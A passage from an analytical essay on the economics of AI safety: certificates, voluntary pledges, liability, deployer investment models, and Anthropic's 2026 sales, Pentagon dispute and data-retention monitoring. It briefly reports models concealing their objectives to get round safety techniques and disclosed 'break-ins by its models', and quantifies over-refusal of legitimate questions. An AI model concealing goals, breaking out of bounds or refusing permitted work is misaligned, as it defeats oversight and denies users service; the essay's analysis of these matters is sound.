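where *v* is what the extra reliability is worth and ℓ is the nuisance of slower answers. Before counting the certificate and any fixed costs, a company gains by offering the reliable model only if Δ is larger than the extra cost of each sale.

With the numbers used above, *v* is 40 (100 − 60) and the extra cost is 35 (85 − 50). Even if the safe model is just as fast, λ has to be above 35/40, so more than 87.5% of users must understand the certificate. A company that could find the users who understand it and sell only to them would need fewer. Still, the result shows that a certificate can easily be unprofitable even when nobody doubts that it is true. Zhang and colleagues also find conditions in which both companies inevitably choose the basic model, although society would be better off if one of them offered the reliable one. Their paper is purely theoretical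 and has no data on how many users understand such certificates.

### Promises that nobody enforces

A company can also promise to behave carefully in future, but buyers have reason to doubt the promise because the company may change its mind when it becomes expensive to keep.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including outside testing of models before release and protection of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

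These scores measure what companies showed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored nothing for them. On the security of model weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy here, because details of their defences could help a thief. But if buyers assumed the worst about silent companies, as Grossman and Milgrom describe, those 11 would have had a strong reason to publish something. Wang and colleagues fault the commitments themselves, which were often vague and came with no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

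Developers have since made more detailed promises in safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The company sorted models into safety levels and promised to define each level before building a model that reached the one below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without defining level 4 in the promised detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the new version contained thresholds for level 4. But the original promise had also covered early-warning tests for level 4 dangers, and these were missing. Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention that it had dropped the promise, so a customer would have had to open a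 marked-up PDF to find out.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the policy again, to give itself more freedom to grow in a competitive market. According to Eadicicco and Goldman's *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, the company said that it had always intended the measures to be flexible, and that if it stopped growing, rivals that cared less about safety could push ahead and make AI as a whole less safe. It also promised to be open about safety in future.

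Other developers moved in the same direction. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that its reviewers share its concern about AI risk. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, said the institute's approach penalised companies that publish their models for anyone to run.

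Some revision is reasonable, because a company writing a policy in 2023 could hardly foresee the models of 2026. But customers can't easily tell whether a revision corrects the policy or weakens it. Even if Anthropic's second reason is right, it may remove most of the promise's commercial value. A customer would want a developer to pause when a model was dangerous and competitors were pressing on, which is when Anthropic argues that stopping would do harm. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. That pledge avoids the problem, but it doesn't require Anthropic to do anything as long as one rival refuses. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

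### Penalties for false claims

A safety claim carries more weight if the company would suffer for lying. In the worked example, an unsafe firm gains 40 per sale by passing as safe. If a court catches a false claim with probability *q* and imposes a penalty of *F* per sale, lying stops paying when

$$qF \ge 40$$

If a company has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be at least 400 per sale, or four times the price, to deter it from cheating. Taking back just the gain of 40 would not deter it, because the expected loss would be only 4.

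Courts make mistakes, and even a safe product sometimes fails, so a safe firm may be punished wrongly. It can bear an expected cost of up to 15, so with a penalty of 400 it will keep making its claim only if the risk of wrongful punishment is below 3.75%. If courts are accurate enough, a plain statement of fact becomes a signal of the kind Spence described, because its expected cost is much higher for a dishonest firm than for an honest one.

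Anthropic's training delay is a small example of how the threat of punishment can make a company's claim more credible. The company first disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and said its purpose was to protect model weights from theft. Tech Trenches distrusts nearly everything about the later announcement but accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It still doubts that the dates were right or that the safety work was adequate.

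Consumer protection law could do something similar for claims to the public. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). They allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, feeds paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading users about the adequacy of its safety testing while weakening safeguards for revenue (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child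 Safety Failures*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The states want civil penalties and court orders that would stop OpenAI from making misleading safety claims. They also want damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The civil penalties matter most for deterrence, since a company that risks losing only its profits from a lie may still think the lie is worth trying.

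If the states win, other developers will have more to fear from making false safety claims, and buyers will have more reason to believe the claims that remain. This should make the most difference for precise claims. A court can establish that a company did not run a test it said it had run, but it would struggle to decide whether a product is "AI you can trust". Careful companies might also say less about safety, because their lawyers would see a legal risk in every claim. Families and officials noticed the harms in these cases, but a developer that exaggerated its defences against a catastrophe might not face a court until the catastrophe had happened.

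OpenAI answered the lawsuits with a safety claim. Its spokesman said the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that it would keep adding safeguards although no system can be perfect (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). In August, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on children's technology, has questioned whether those protections work as intended, according to Outlook India. A parent choosing between chatbots cannot tell from OpenAI's statement whether OpenAI or Common Sense Media is right.

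## Which harms buyers will pay to avoid

Verification helps buyers find the safety they want, but it gives them no reason to pay for safety that benefits only other people. A parent choosing a chatbot, for example, would pay mainly for protections that help her own child, even if she could check every safety claim. She gains little from the chatbot's refusal to help strangers write software for cyberattacks, so she has little reason to pay extra for that refusal.

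### One developer and several deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much firms would spend on safety if they knew exactly what they were getting. One developer sells access to its AI model to several deployers, which compete with each other. The deployers might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The firms move in this order:

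1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add at its own expense.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell.

Every firm knows the outcome of the earlier steps, so before a deployer agrees to a fee, it knows how much safety training the model has had. This avoids the problem in Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't observe quality before they buy.

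An agency's cost of handling one booking is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

- *n* is the total investment in safety, measured in training examples. It combines the developer's examples with the agency's own, but the developer's count for less because they fit the agency's business less closely.
- *a* is the cost that no amount of safety training can remove, including some accidents.
- *b* is the cost of errors to the agency, per booking, when the model has had almost no safety training.
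- *β* describes how quickly errors fall as training grows. If β is 1, twice as many examples halve the cost of errors.

Each example costs the agency λ, and *A* is the profit it would lose if its cost per booking rose by $1. The agency therefore wants to make *Ab*/*n*^β + λ*n*, the cost of errors plus the cost of training, as small as possible. It should add examples until the next one saves no more than λ, which happens at

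$$n^* = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If the developer's training already reaches this level, the agency adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference.

In an invented example, β is 1, *b* is $10, each training example costs $10, and a $1 rise in the cost per booking would cost the agency $1 million a year. The agency then wants 1,000 examples, which cost $10,000 and leave errors that do another $10,000 of damage.

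Suppose the agency bears only a quarter of the damage and its customers bear the rest. For the agency, *b* falls to $2.50, and it wants half as many examples, 500. It spends $5,000 on training, and errors do $20,000 of damage, of which the agency pays $5,000 and its customers $15,000. The agency is $10,000 better off, but the total cost of training and errors has risen from $20,000 to $25,000.

The agency knew exactly how safe the chatbot was in both cases, but it bought less safety in the second because the benefit went to somebody else. If it bore only 1% of the damage, it would want 100 examples, and if it bore none, it wouldn't pay for any safety training.

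### Who invests too much and who too little

In Tsoy's model, competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the joint profit of the developer and all the deployers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but the industry as a whole does not. With five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims to invest about 53% more in safety than would maximise joint profit.

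The agencies don't necessarily invest too much for society. In the same example, they aim for about 3% less than would be best for firms and customers together, though in more competitive markets they exceed that level too. Neither standard counts the direct harm that accidents do to customers. More competition doesn't necessarily produce more safety, because each additional rival reduces an agency's sales and therefore its return on safety training. Going from two agencies to five lowers the level each one wants by about 17%.

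A developer's safety training benefits every deployer at once, so training is often the cheapest place to do safety work, but the developer must recover the cost through fees. Suppose it could spend $100,000 on training that would save five agencies $30,000 each. The total saving is $150,000, so the investment is worth making. But if bargaining gives the developer half of each agency's saving, it gets back only $75,000 and does not invest. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it more, but each negotiates its own fee, and only after the developer has decided what to spend.

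The agencies may then do the training themselves, spending a total of $150,000 to reach a level of safety that the developer could have provided for $100,000. In that case, the developer's reluctance wastes money but doesn't make the product less safe. The reluctance does reduce safety when the deployers add no training, because the product's safety then depends only on the developer's investment.

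A flat subscription encourages the developer to invest more than a per-token charge does, because charging per token makes every booking more expensive for the agency and leaves less of the gain for the developer to collect.

### Regulation in Tsoy's model

A regulator's minimum safety level for deployers' products changes nothing if it is below the level deployers already want. A minimum above that level makes them invest more, and the developer does not respond by investing less. Tsoy contrasts this result with a single-deployer model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak safety rules can backfire.

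The regulator can instead set a minimum requirement for the developer. If deployers also do some training themselves, a moderate requirement can raise the industry's joint profit, because it moves work to the developer, which can do it once for all of them. The developer earns less, though, and may leave the market if the requirement is too strict. Too strict a requirement on deployers may lead them to stop using AI.

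Fines for accidents work by raising *b*. Subsidies make safety training cheaper without reducing firms' profits, but somebody has to fund them. All these results assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its rules perfectly, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### What the model leaves out

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. A firm can use past complaints to estimate the cost of bad advice about cancellations, but it has no such record for an AI-assisted epidemic, which could cause far more damage than the firm could pay for.

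The main model also has a single developer, so that developer loses no customers if it delays release to make its product safer. An appendix sketches a market with several developers. Deployers can then threaten to switch, which lowers the fees they pay but leaves investment in safety unchanged. This result depends on switching being costly, since otherwise the developers would cut prices until none made a profit. The appendix doesn't cover a race to release first.

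Another assumption in the model is that safety training never makes the product less useful. Its conclusions therefore apply better to established businesses that use AI for routine work than to frontier developers.

### Who suffers from each kind of failure

Unreliable advice is the failure deployers have most reason to prevent. A travel agency loses customers over it, and a hospital may face malpractice claims. But the patient bears much of the harm, and the hospital pays only if someone traces the injury to its advice. If a model fails to recommend a test and the patient's disease progresses, nobody may ever connect the two, and the hospital then bears almost none of the harm.

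A hospital also has no reason to consider how its choice affects other hospitals. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few models underlie products in many industries, so one fault can cause failures in all of them at once. A hospital that picks the most popular model slightly increases this risk for everyone and isn't charged for it.

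A hospital can expect to answer for a leak of patient data even if the vendor caused it, so it has a financial reason to prefer a vendor that protects data well.

Misuse mostly harms people other than the buyer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the subject's consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, while the customer who made the image gets what he wanted. Honest customers would not object to safeguards against such images but have little reason to pay for them, and dishonest customers would pay to avoid the safeguards.

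A hospital that pays extra for a model less likely to cause an epidemic gets only a tiny part of the benefit, and it would get the same protection if others paid and it didn't. Each buyer can therefore reasonably decline to pay, even if all would be better off if everyone paid. Bengio and colleagues add that firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are widely spread, delayed or hard to trace, and an AI catastrophe could be all three.

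Some safety work benefits both buyers and outsiders. Defences that protect customer records from theft may also make the model itself harder to steal, and a model that follows its instructions more reliably may be less dangerous in other settings. In such cases customers pay for some of the public's protection without intending to. But other safety work does nothing for the buyer. For example, a hospital gets no better service from a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

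### What the contract leaves to the customer

Contracts can change how much of the damage a buyer bears. OpenAI's standard agreement for business customers, in its version of May 2025, provides the service "as is". OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation but not that the answers will be accurate, and it makes customers responsible for checking them. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same disclaimer of accuracy in the version updated in May 2026. The 2025 agreement divides the main losses as follows:

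| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The customer relies on a wrong answer | Mostly the customer, which can't claim indirect losses such as lost profits or recover more than a year's fees |
| An outsider sues over a product the customer built on the model | The customer, which also covers OpenAI's costs |
| An outsider sues because the service infringes intellectual property | OpenAI, with some exceptions but no limit on the amount |
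| OpenAI breaks its security commitments | OpenAI, including for indirect losses, up to a year's fees |

OpenAI's limits on what a customer can claim do not apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately. ConductAtlas describes similar limits in Anthropic's business terms.

OpenAI thus accepts more responsibility for data security than for the quality of its answers. It also gives customers an independent auditor's report on its security if they request it. This fits the idea that sellers offer assurance where buyers demand it, although security commitments may simply be easier to write down and check than a promise of good advice.

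Such disclaimers were already standard in 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI, and found that all five disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy. Anthropic's terms protected the developer most. Businesses that connected their products to its models had to cover it against almost any resulting claim, even if they had followed all its rules. The institute thought that smaller firms probably lacked the bargaining power to change such terms. It was arguing against a proposal to regulate only the companies that deploy AI, whose supporters expected those companies to then demand safety from developers.

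Sellers can change their terms quickly when buyers worry about a loss, as they did over copyright. An author whose work a model copies is not part of the sale, but a business that publishes the copied text can be sued. In late 2023, Anthropic began covering its business customers against such claims. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Adobe, IBM and Shutterstock among the companies that offered similar protection. The law had turned harm to authors into a risk for customers, and sellers competed to remove that risk. A promise to pay for lawsuits gives the developer a reason to reduce copying, though it does not itself make a model copy less.

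### How liability changes what buyers want

Whether the developer or the deployer pays may matter less than it seems. In an appendix, Tsoy considers a law that moves existing liability from deployers to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover the expected cost, and investment in safety stays the same. Making either of them pay for harm that outsiders previously bore has a larger effect. In the travel example, an agency that had to pay for all the damage instead of a quarter of it would return to 1,000 training examples. But if safety training can't prevent most accidents, the new liability mainly reduces profits and may lower investment.

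This reasoning assumes that deployers know how safe the model is. When they don't, a developer that refuses to guarantee its model's answers also deprives them of a credible signal of safety. Disclaimers can therefore do more damage in the real market than in the market Tsoy models.

Outsiders have not agreed to the contract, so its disclaimers generally do not prevent them from suing for negligence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer may not escape liability by showing that its rivals are equally careless. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing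 AI risk, could help courts decide what reasonable care requires.

Suing is still difficult. Bengio and colleagues note that the injured person may be unable to trace the harm to a design choice, partly because developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Developers, deployers and users may also each have contributed to the harm. The EU considered a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

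Liability is also limited by what a developer can pay. If a developer worth $200 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth, so the threat of lawsuits would give it too little reason to prevent such a disaster. The US nuclear industry has faced this problem for decades. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability for an accident at the most that insurance will cover. The cap makes it easier to pay victims quickly but does nothing to limit the damage. Kierans and colleagues still suggest a similar bargain for AI, in which developers would accept certification of their safety practices in return for a cap on liability.

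### The price of a later release

A developer has to weigh what customers will pay for safety against the money and time needed to provide it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals, but they do not estimate how much.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $50 million a week. A six-week delay would cost $300 million. The hospital in the first section would pay up to $300,000 a year more for a steadier model, so the developer would need at least 1,000 such customers for a year to recover its loss. It would need more if a rival released a similar model in the meantime and some customers switched to it permanently.

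Rivalry makes caution more expensive than it would otherwise be. Suppose two developers each make a profit of 10 if both launch immediately. A month of extra testing costs a developer 1 in delayed sales. If only one of them waits, it also loses customers worth 4 to the other. One developer's profit is then:

| | The rival waits | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| The developer waits | 9 | 5 |
| The developer launches | 14 | 10 |

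Launching immediately earns a developer 5 more than waiting to test, whatever its rival does. Testing alone would be worthwhile only if customers rewarded it with at least 5. If a law or an agreement made both developers wait, each would lose only 1. Anthropic's pledge to slow down only if every rival does the same makes commercial sense here. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem between countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety rules that could slow their own AI industry if others do not adopt them.

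The numbers would be different if testing mainly found faults customers care about. A developer that released a model with obvious errors could lose more customers than it gained by being early. Developers have the strongest incentive to rush tests for misuse and large-scale harm, because few customers would notice if a developer skipped them.

### Refused requests

Safeguards can also make a product worse for the people who pay for it. A model that declines dangerous requests will sometimes decline harmless ones. A doctor who asks what dose of a drug is lethal usually wants to protect a patient, but the same question could come from a poisoner. Developers call the usefulness lost through safety training an "alignment tax", which includes answers too hedged to be of much help.

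Suppose a hospital puts a million questions a year to a model whose safeguard wrongly blocks one in 500. If each of the 2,000 refusals wastes three minutes of staff time, the hospital loses 100 hours of work a year. That is little for a large hospital, but if the safeguard protects only outsiders, the hospital gets nothing in return and would prefer a model without it. The developer may then have to charge less than its rivals, even if it can prove that its safeguard works. A safeguard that blocks fewer legitimate questions would reduce the problem.

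### Newcomers under less pressure

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) study how the trade-off between safety and performance affects competition between an established developer and a newcomer. In their model, users want performance, and a company's reputation suffers if its product falls below a certain level of safety. The established company has to meet a stricter level because more people use its products, which makes the public more likely to discover failures, and because some regulation applies mainly to companies that train models with large amounts of computing power.

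Each company decides how much of its training data should teach the model to perform well and how much should teach it to be safe. Because these aims conflict to some extent, the established company gives up some performance that it cannot regain by collecting more data. A newcomer with no safety requirement can devote all its data to performance. Even if the established company has unlimited data, the newcomer can match its performance with roughly

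$$N \approx G^{-1/\nu}$$

examples, leaving out a constant factor. Here *G* is the performance that the established company loses to safety, and ν describes how quickly a model's errors fall as its data grows. With an estimate of 0.34 for language models, doubling *G* cuts the data that the newcomer needs to about an eighth. If safety and performance conflict less, *G* is smaller and the newcomer needs more.

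When the established company's data is limited, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the established company has. If the established company has a small dataset, the newcomer needs about as much data. In a middle range, the newcomer needs only eight times as much data as before when the established company's dataset grows 16-fold. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing.

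Jagadeesan and colleagues see the main benefit as letting new companies enter a market that large firms might otherwise dominate. The result is less welcome for a developer hoping to sell safety, because nobody in their model pays the established company for its extra safety. That company is safer because it fears a scandal, and its customers leave if a less safe product performs better.

The paper's mathematics describes a much simpler system than a modern chatbot, and the paper assumes the difference in scrutiny without measuring it. The assumption seems more plausible for public scandals than for hospital purchases. A hospital that questions vendors before sharing patient records, as Reid Health does, may trust an unknown company less than it trusts OpenAI.

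The newcomer's advantage shrinks as its safety requirement approaches that of the established company. Halving the difference between the two requirements at first multiplies the data the newcomer needs to catch up by about eight, and later halvings multiply it by more. If both faced the same requirement, no amount of data would let the newcomer catch up with a company that had unlimited data. Equal scrutiny would therefore protect careful developers from less careful rivals, but make it harder for new developers to enter the market.

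## Whether a reputation for safety has sold AI

Anthropic is the developer most closely identified with safety, so its sales are the nearest thing to a test of whether that reputation wins customers. Its chief executive, Amodei, thinks it does. He told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that large businesses want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Anthropic's business sales have grown enormously, but its models are also good at writing code, and revenue figures don't show why customers bought them.

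### Growth from 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $1 billion a year, according to Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025). By June 2026 the rate was $47 billion, 80% of it from businesses, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026).

Anthropic published its share sale prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, compared with about 950 the year before.

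For every $100 that customers had spent on Claude a year earlier, they were now spending roughly $900, including those who cut back or left. Total revenue grew about fourteenfold between the two half-years, so existing customers probably supplied more than half of the growth. These customers could judge Claude from their own use, whereas a reputation should matter most for a first purchase. A reputation for safety may still have helped later, for example if a bank that began by using Claude for coding went on to trust it with more sensitive work.

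The quarterly figures can be compared with the year's news about Anthropic and safety. Mowshowitz reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives the growth rates. The other two revenue figures can be calculated from these and the half-year total.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | News about Anthropic and safety |
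|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | about $4.7 billion | – | It loosens its safety policy and refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| April to June | about $11.6 billion | 145% | It releases Fable, a version of its Mythos model with more safeguards, and starts keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | 45% | It discloses break-ins by its models and relaxes the data rule |

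Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after it loosened its safety policy, which suggests that customers were not buying mainly because of the policy. But Anthropic also refused the Pentagon in February, which probably improved its reputation with some buyers.

### What customers were paying for

Coding is the best-supported explanation for the growth. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed business buyers twice in 2025. It estimated Claude's share of business use of AI for coding at 42% mid-year and 54% by December, against about 21% for OpenAI. InterCapital, an investment firm, gives the same range. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. In its mid-year survey, only 11% of buyers had changed supplier in the past year, and buyers changed models more for better performance than for a lower price.

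The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 also points to performance. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to users disliking three successive versions of Claude Opus while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. His other suggested causes are the 30-day data rule and a seasonal dip. Customers also move quickly to the newest models. Yeni Safak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

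Low prices explain little of Anthropic's success. In August, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers were apparently willing to pay more where they thought quality mattered, as on OpenRouter. But the company faces some price pressure. It cut Opus prices by 20% in September, after OpenAI cut its own prices by 80% in July.

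Some customers left because they didn't trust Anthropic to stay out of their markets, a concern separate from safety. Startup founders and software executives said they began turning to cheaper models after Anthropic launched products that competed with those of other software companies, according to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. Some saw one such product, Claude Design, as a rival to Figma, a design company that was Anthropic's partner.

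Reliability and data protection are harder to separate from a reputation for safety, because buyers often mean these things when they say "safe". Amodei's remark about trust and reliability is also about benefits to the buyer, not protection for outsiders.

InterCapital makes the strongest claim for reputation. It calls Anthropic the "default choice" in finance, law, defence and healthcare, and attributes this to the company's published safety research and unusual governance, which buyers in these industries examine before they sign. But it also says that business customers who replace another company's model with Claude most often cite Claude's reasoning and ability to handle long documents. Safety may therefore help Anthropic become an acceptable supplier, with performance deciding who wins the contract. This is an investment firm's view of what customers want, and its inclusion of defence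 is odd after the events of February 2026.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' profits against other interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. But when Anthropic explains how it wins business customers, it emphasises experience with the product. It says that people who see Claude's value for themselves "become advocates within their organizations", in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

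Anthropic warns more specifically that its safety precautions could slow its progress compared with rivals that do not take them, Yeni Safak reports. It also expects that the differences between leading models may narrow. If that happens, buyers will have less reason to choose on ability, and either safety or price could become the deciding factor.

Another warning is that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned with human intentions, because the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If that happens, Anthropic will find it harder to prove to customers that its models are safe.

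Anthropic's reputation also depends partly on its rivals. In a passage quoted by Boston 25 News, the company says that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm. If buyers blame all developers for one developer's accident, being careful does less to protect a company's reputation.

Investors should not read too much into any one of these warnings. Companies going public commonly list a great many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A risk factor describes what could happen, not how much business the company has lost.

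### The dispute with the Pentagon

Eadicicco and Goldman report that in February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract and be blacklisted. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

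On 27 February the Pentagon dropped Anthropic and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. OpenAI took its place the next day (Help Net Security, *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?*, 2026). President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September, however, a divided appeals court upheld a designation made under a separate law, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. As a customer, the government treated a supplier's firm principles as a danger. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's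 ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk.

The dispute was about limits on use, and it proved nothing about how safe Claude is. A customer can read such limits in a contract before signing, but can't tell from them how often the model makes mistakes or whether its safeguards work. The limits protected third parties, and the buyer wanted them removed. Other customers may have learned that Anthropic will stand by its terms when that is expensive. This could matter to a hospital that relies on the company's promise not to train models on patient records.

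The lost contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and total revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so the dispute did no visible damage to overall sales. Help Net Security's commentary describes the public as rallying around Anthropic, but that support did not necessarily lead to contracts, and sales were already growing fast. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the conflict, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

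A second clash with the government affected customers directly. In June the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, asks why a company that calls its models so dangerous would fight a government that acts on the warning. The episode showed customers that a developer known for such warnings could suddenly lose the right to supply its best product.

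### Monitoring for misuse and the wish for privacy

Safety conflicted with sales most clearly over customers' data. Many companies want to buy AI with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer discards each prompt and answer after analysing them. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this option for Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and began keeping the data for 30 days.

The company had a serious reason. A skilled attacker can split a cyberattack into requests that look harmless individually and spread them over several sessions and accounts. Only someone who can examine the requests together will see the pattern. Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, because a thief using a bank's account may look like an ordinary employee until somebody compares the requests over time.

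Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a company report that said it would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and answers (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Anthropic was now in the position of the cautious developer in the earlier example, which pays for caution while its rival picks up its customers.

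Companies in regulated industries generally accepted the case for monitoring but still found the models difficult to use. A bank that let Anthropic hold its data would have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive information. Some companies must also limit who sees privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic employee checking for misuse would be an outsider.

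On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and it began an early release in late November. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Metz's report describe how it works:

1. The customer keeps 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs, periodically scans the data for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons.
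3. If the software finds something suspicious, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the data.
4. The customer's own staff decide what to do.

More than 100 customers helped with the design, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. The head of security at Wells Fargo said the system gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". Another customer said it could now use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it could not before. These statements come from Anthropic's own announcement, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the 100 companies were a self-selected group of large buyers. The statements are still good evidence that data protection can decide a sale, because these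 customers name a specific obstacle and explain what removing it lets them buy.

Anthropic charges nothing extra for the new system, and customers pay only their cloud provider for storage. The company gains if regulated companies buy more of its best models.

People outside the sale may be less well protected than under the original rule. The customer now has to assign staff to review alerts, and an attack may continue if the customer ignores them. If the person misusing the model controls the customer's account, the alert details go to that person. An attacker who uses accounts at several companies would leave part of the evidence in each company's cloud, and Anthropic's announcement does not explain how its software would connect the parts. Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until the system was ready, temporarily giving up stored data that it had described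 as necessary for effective detection.

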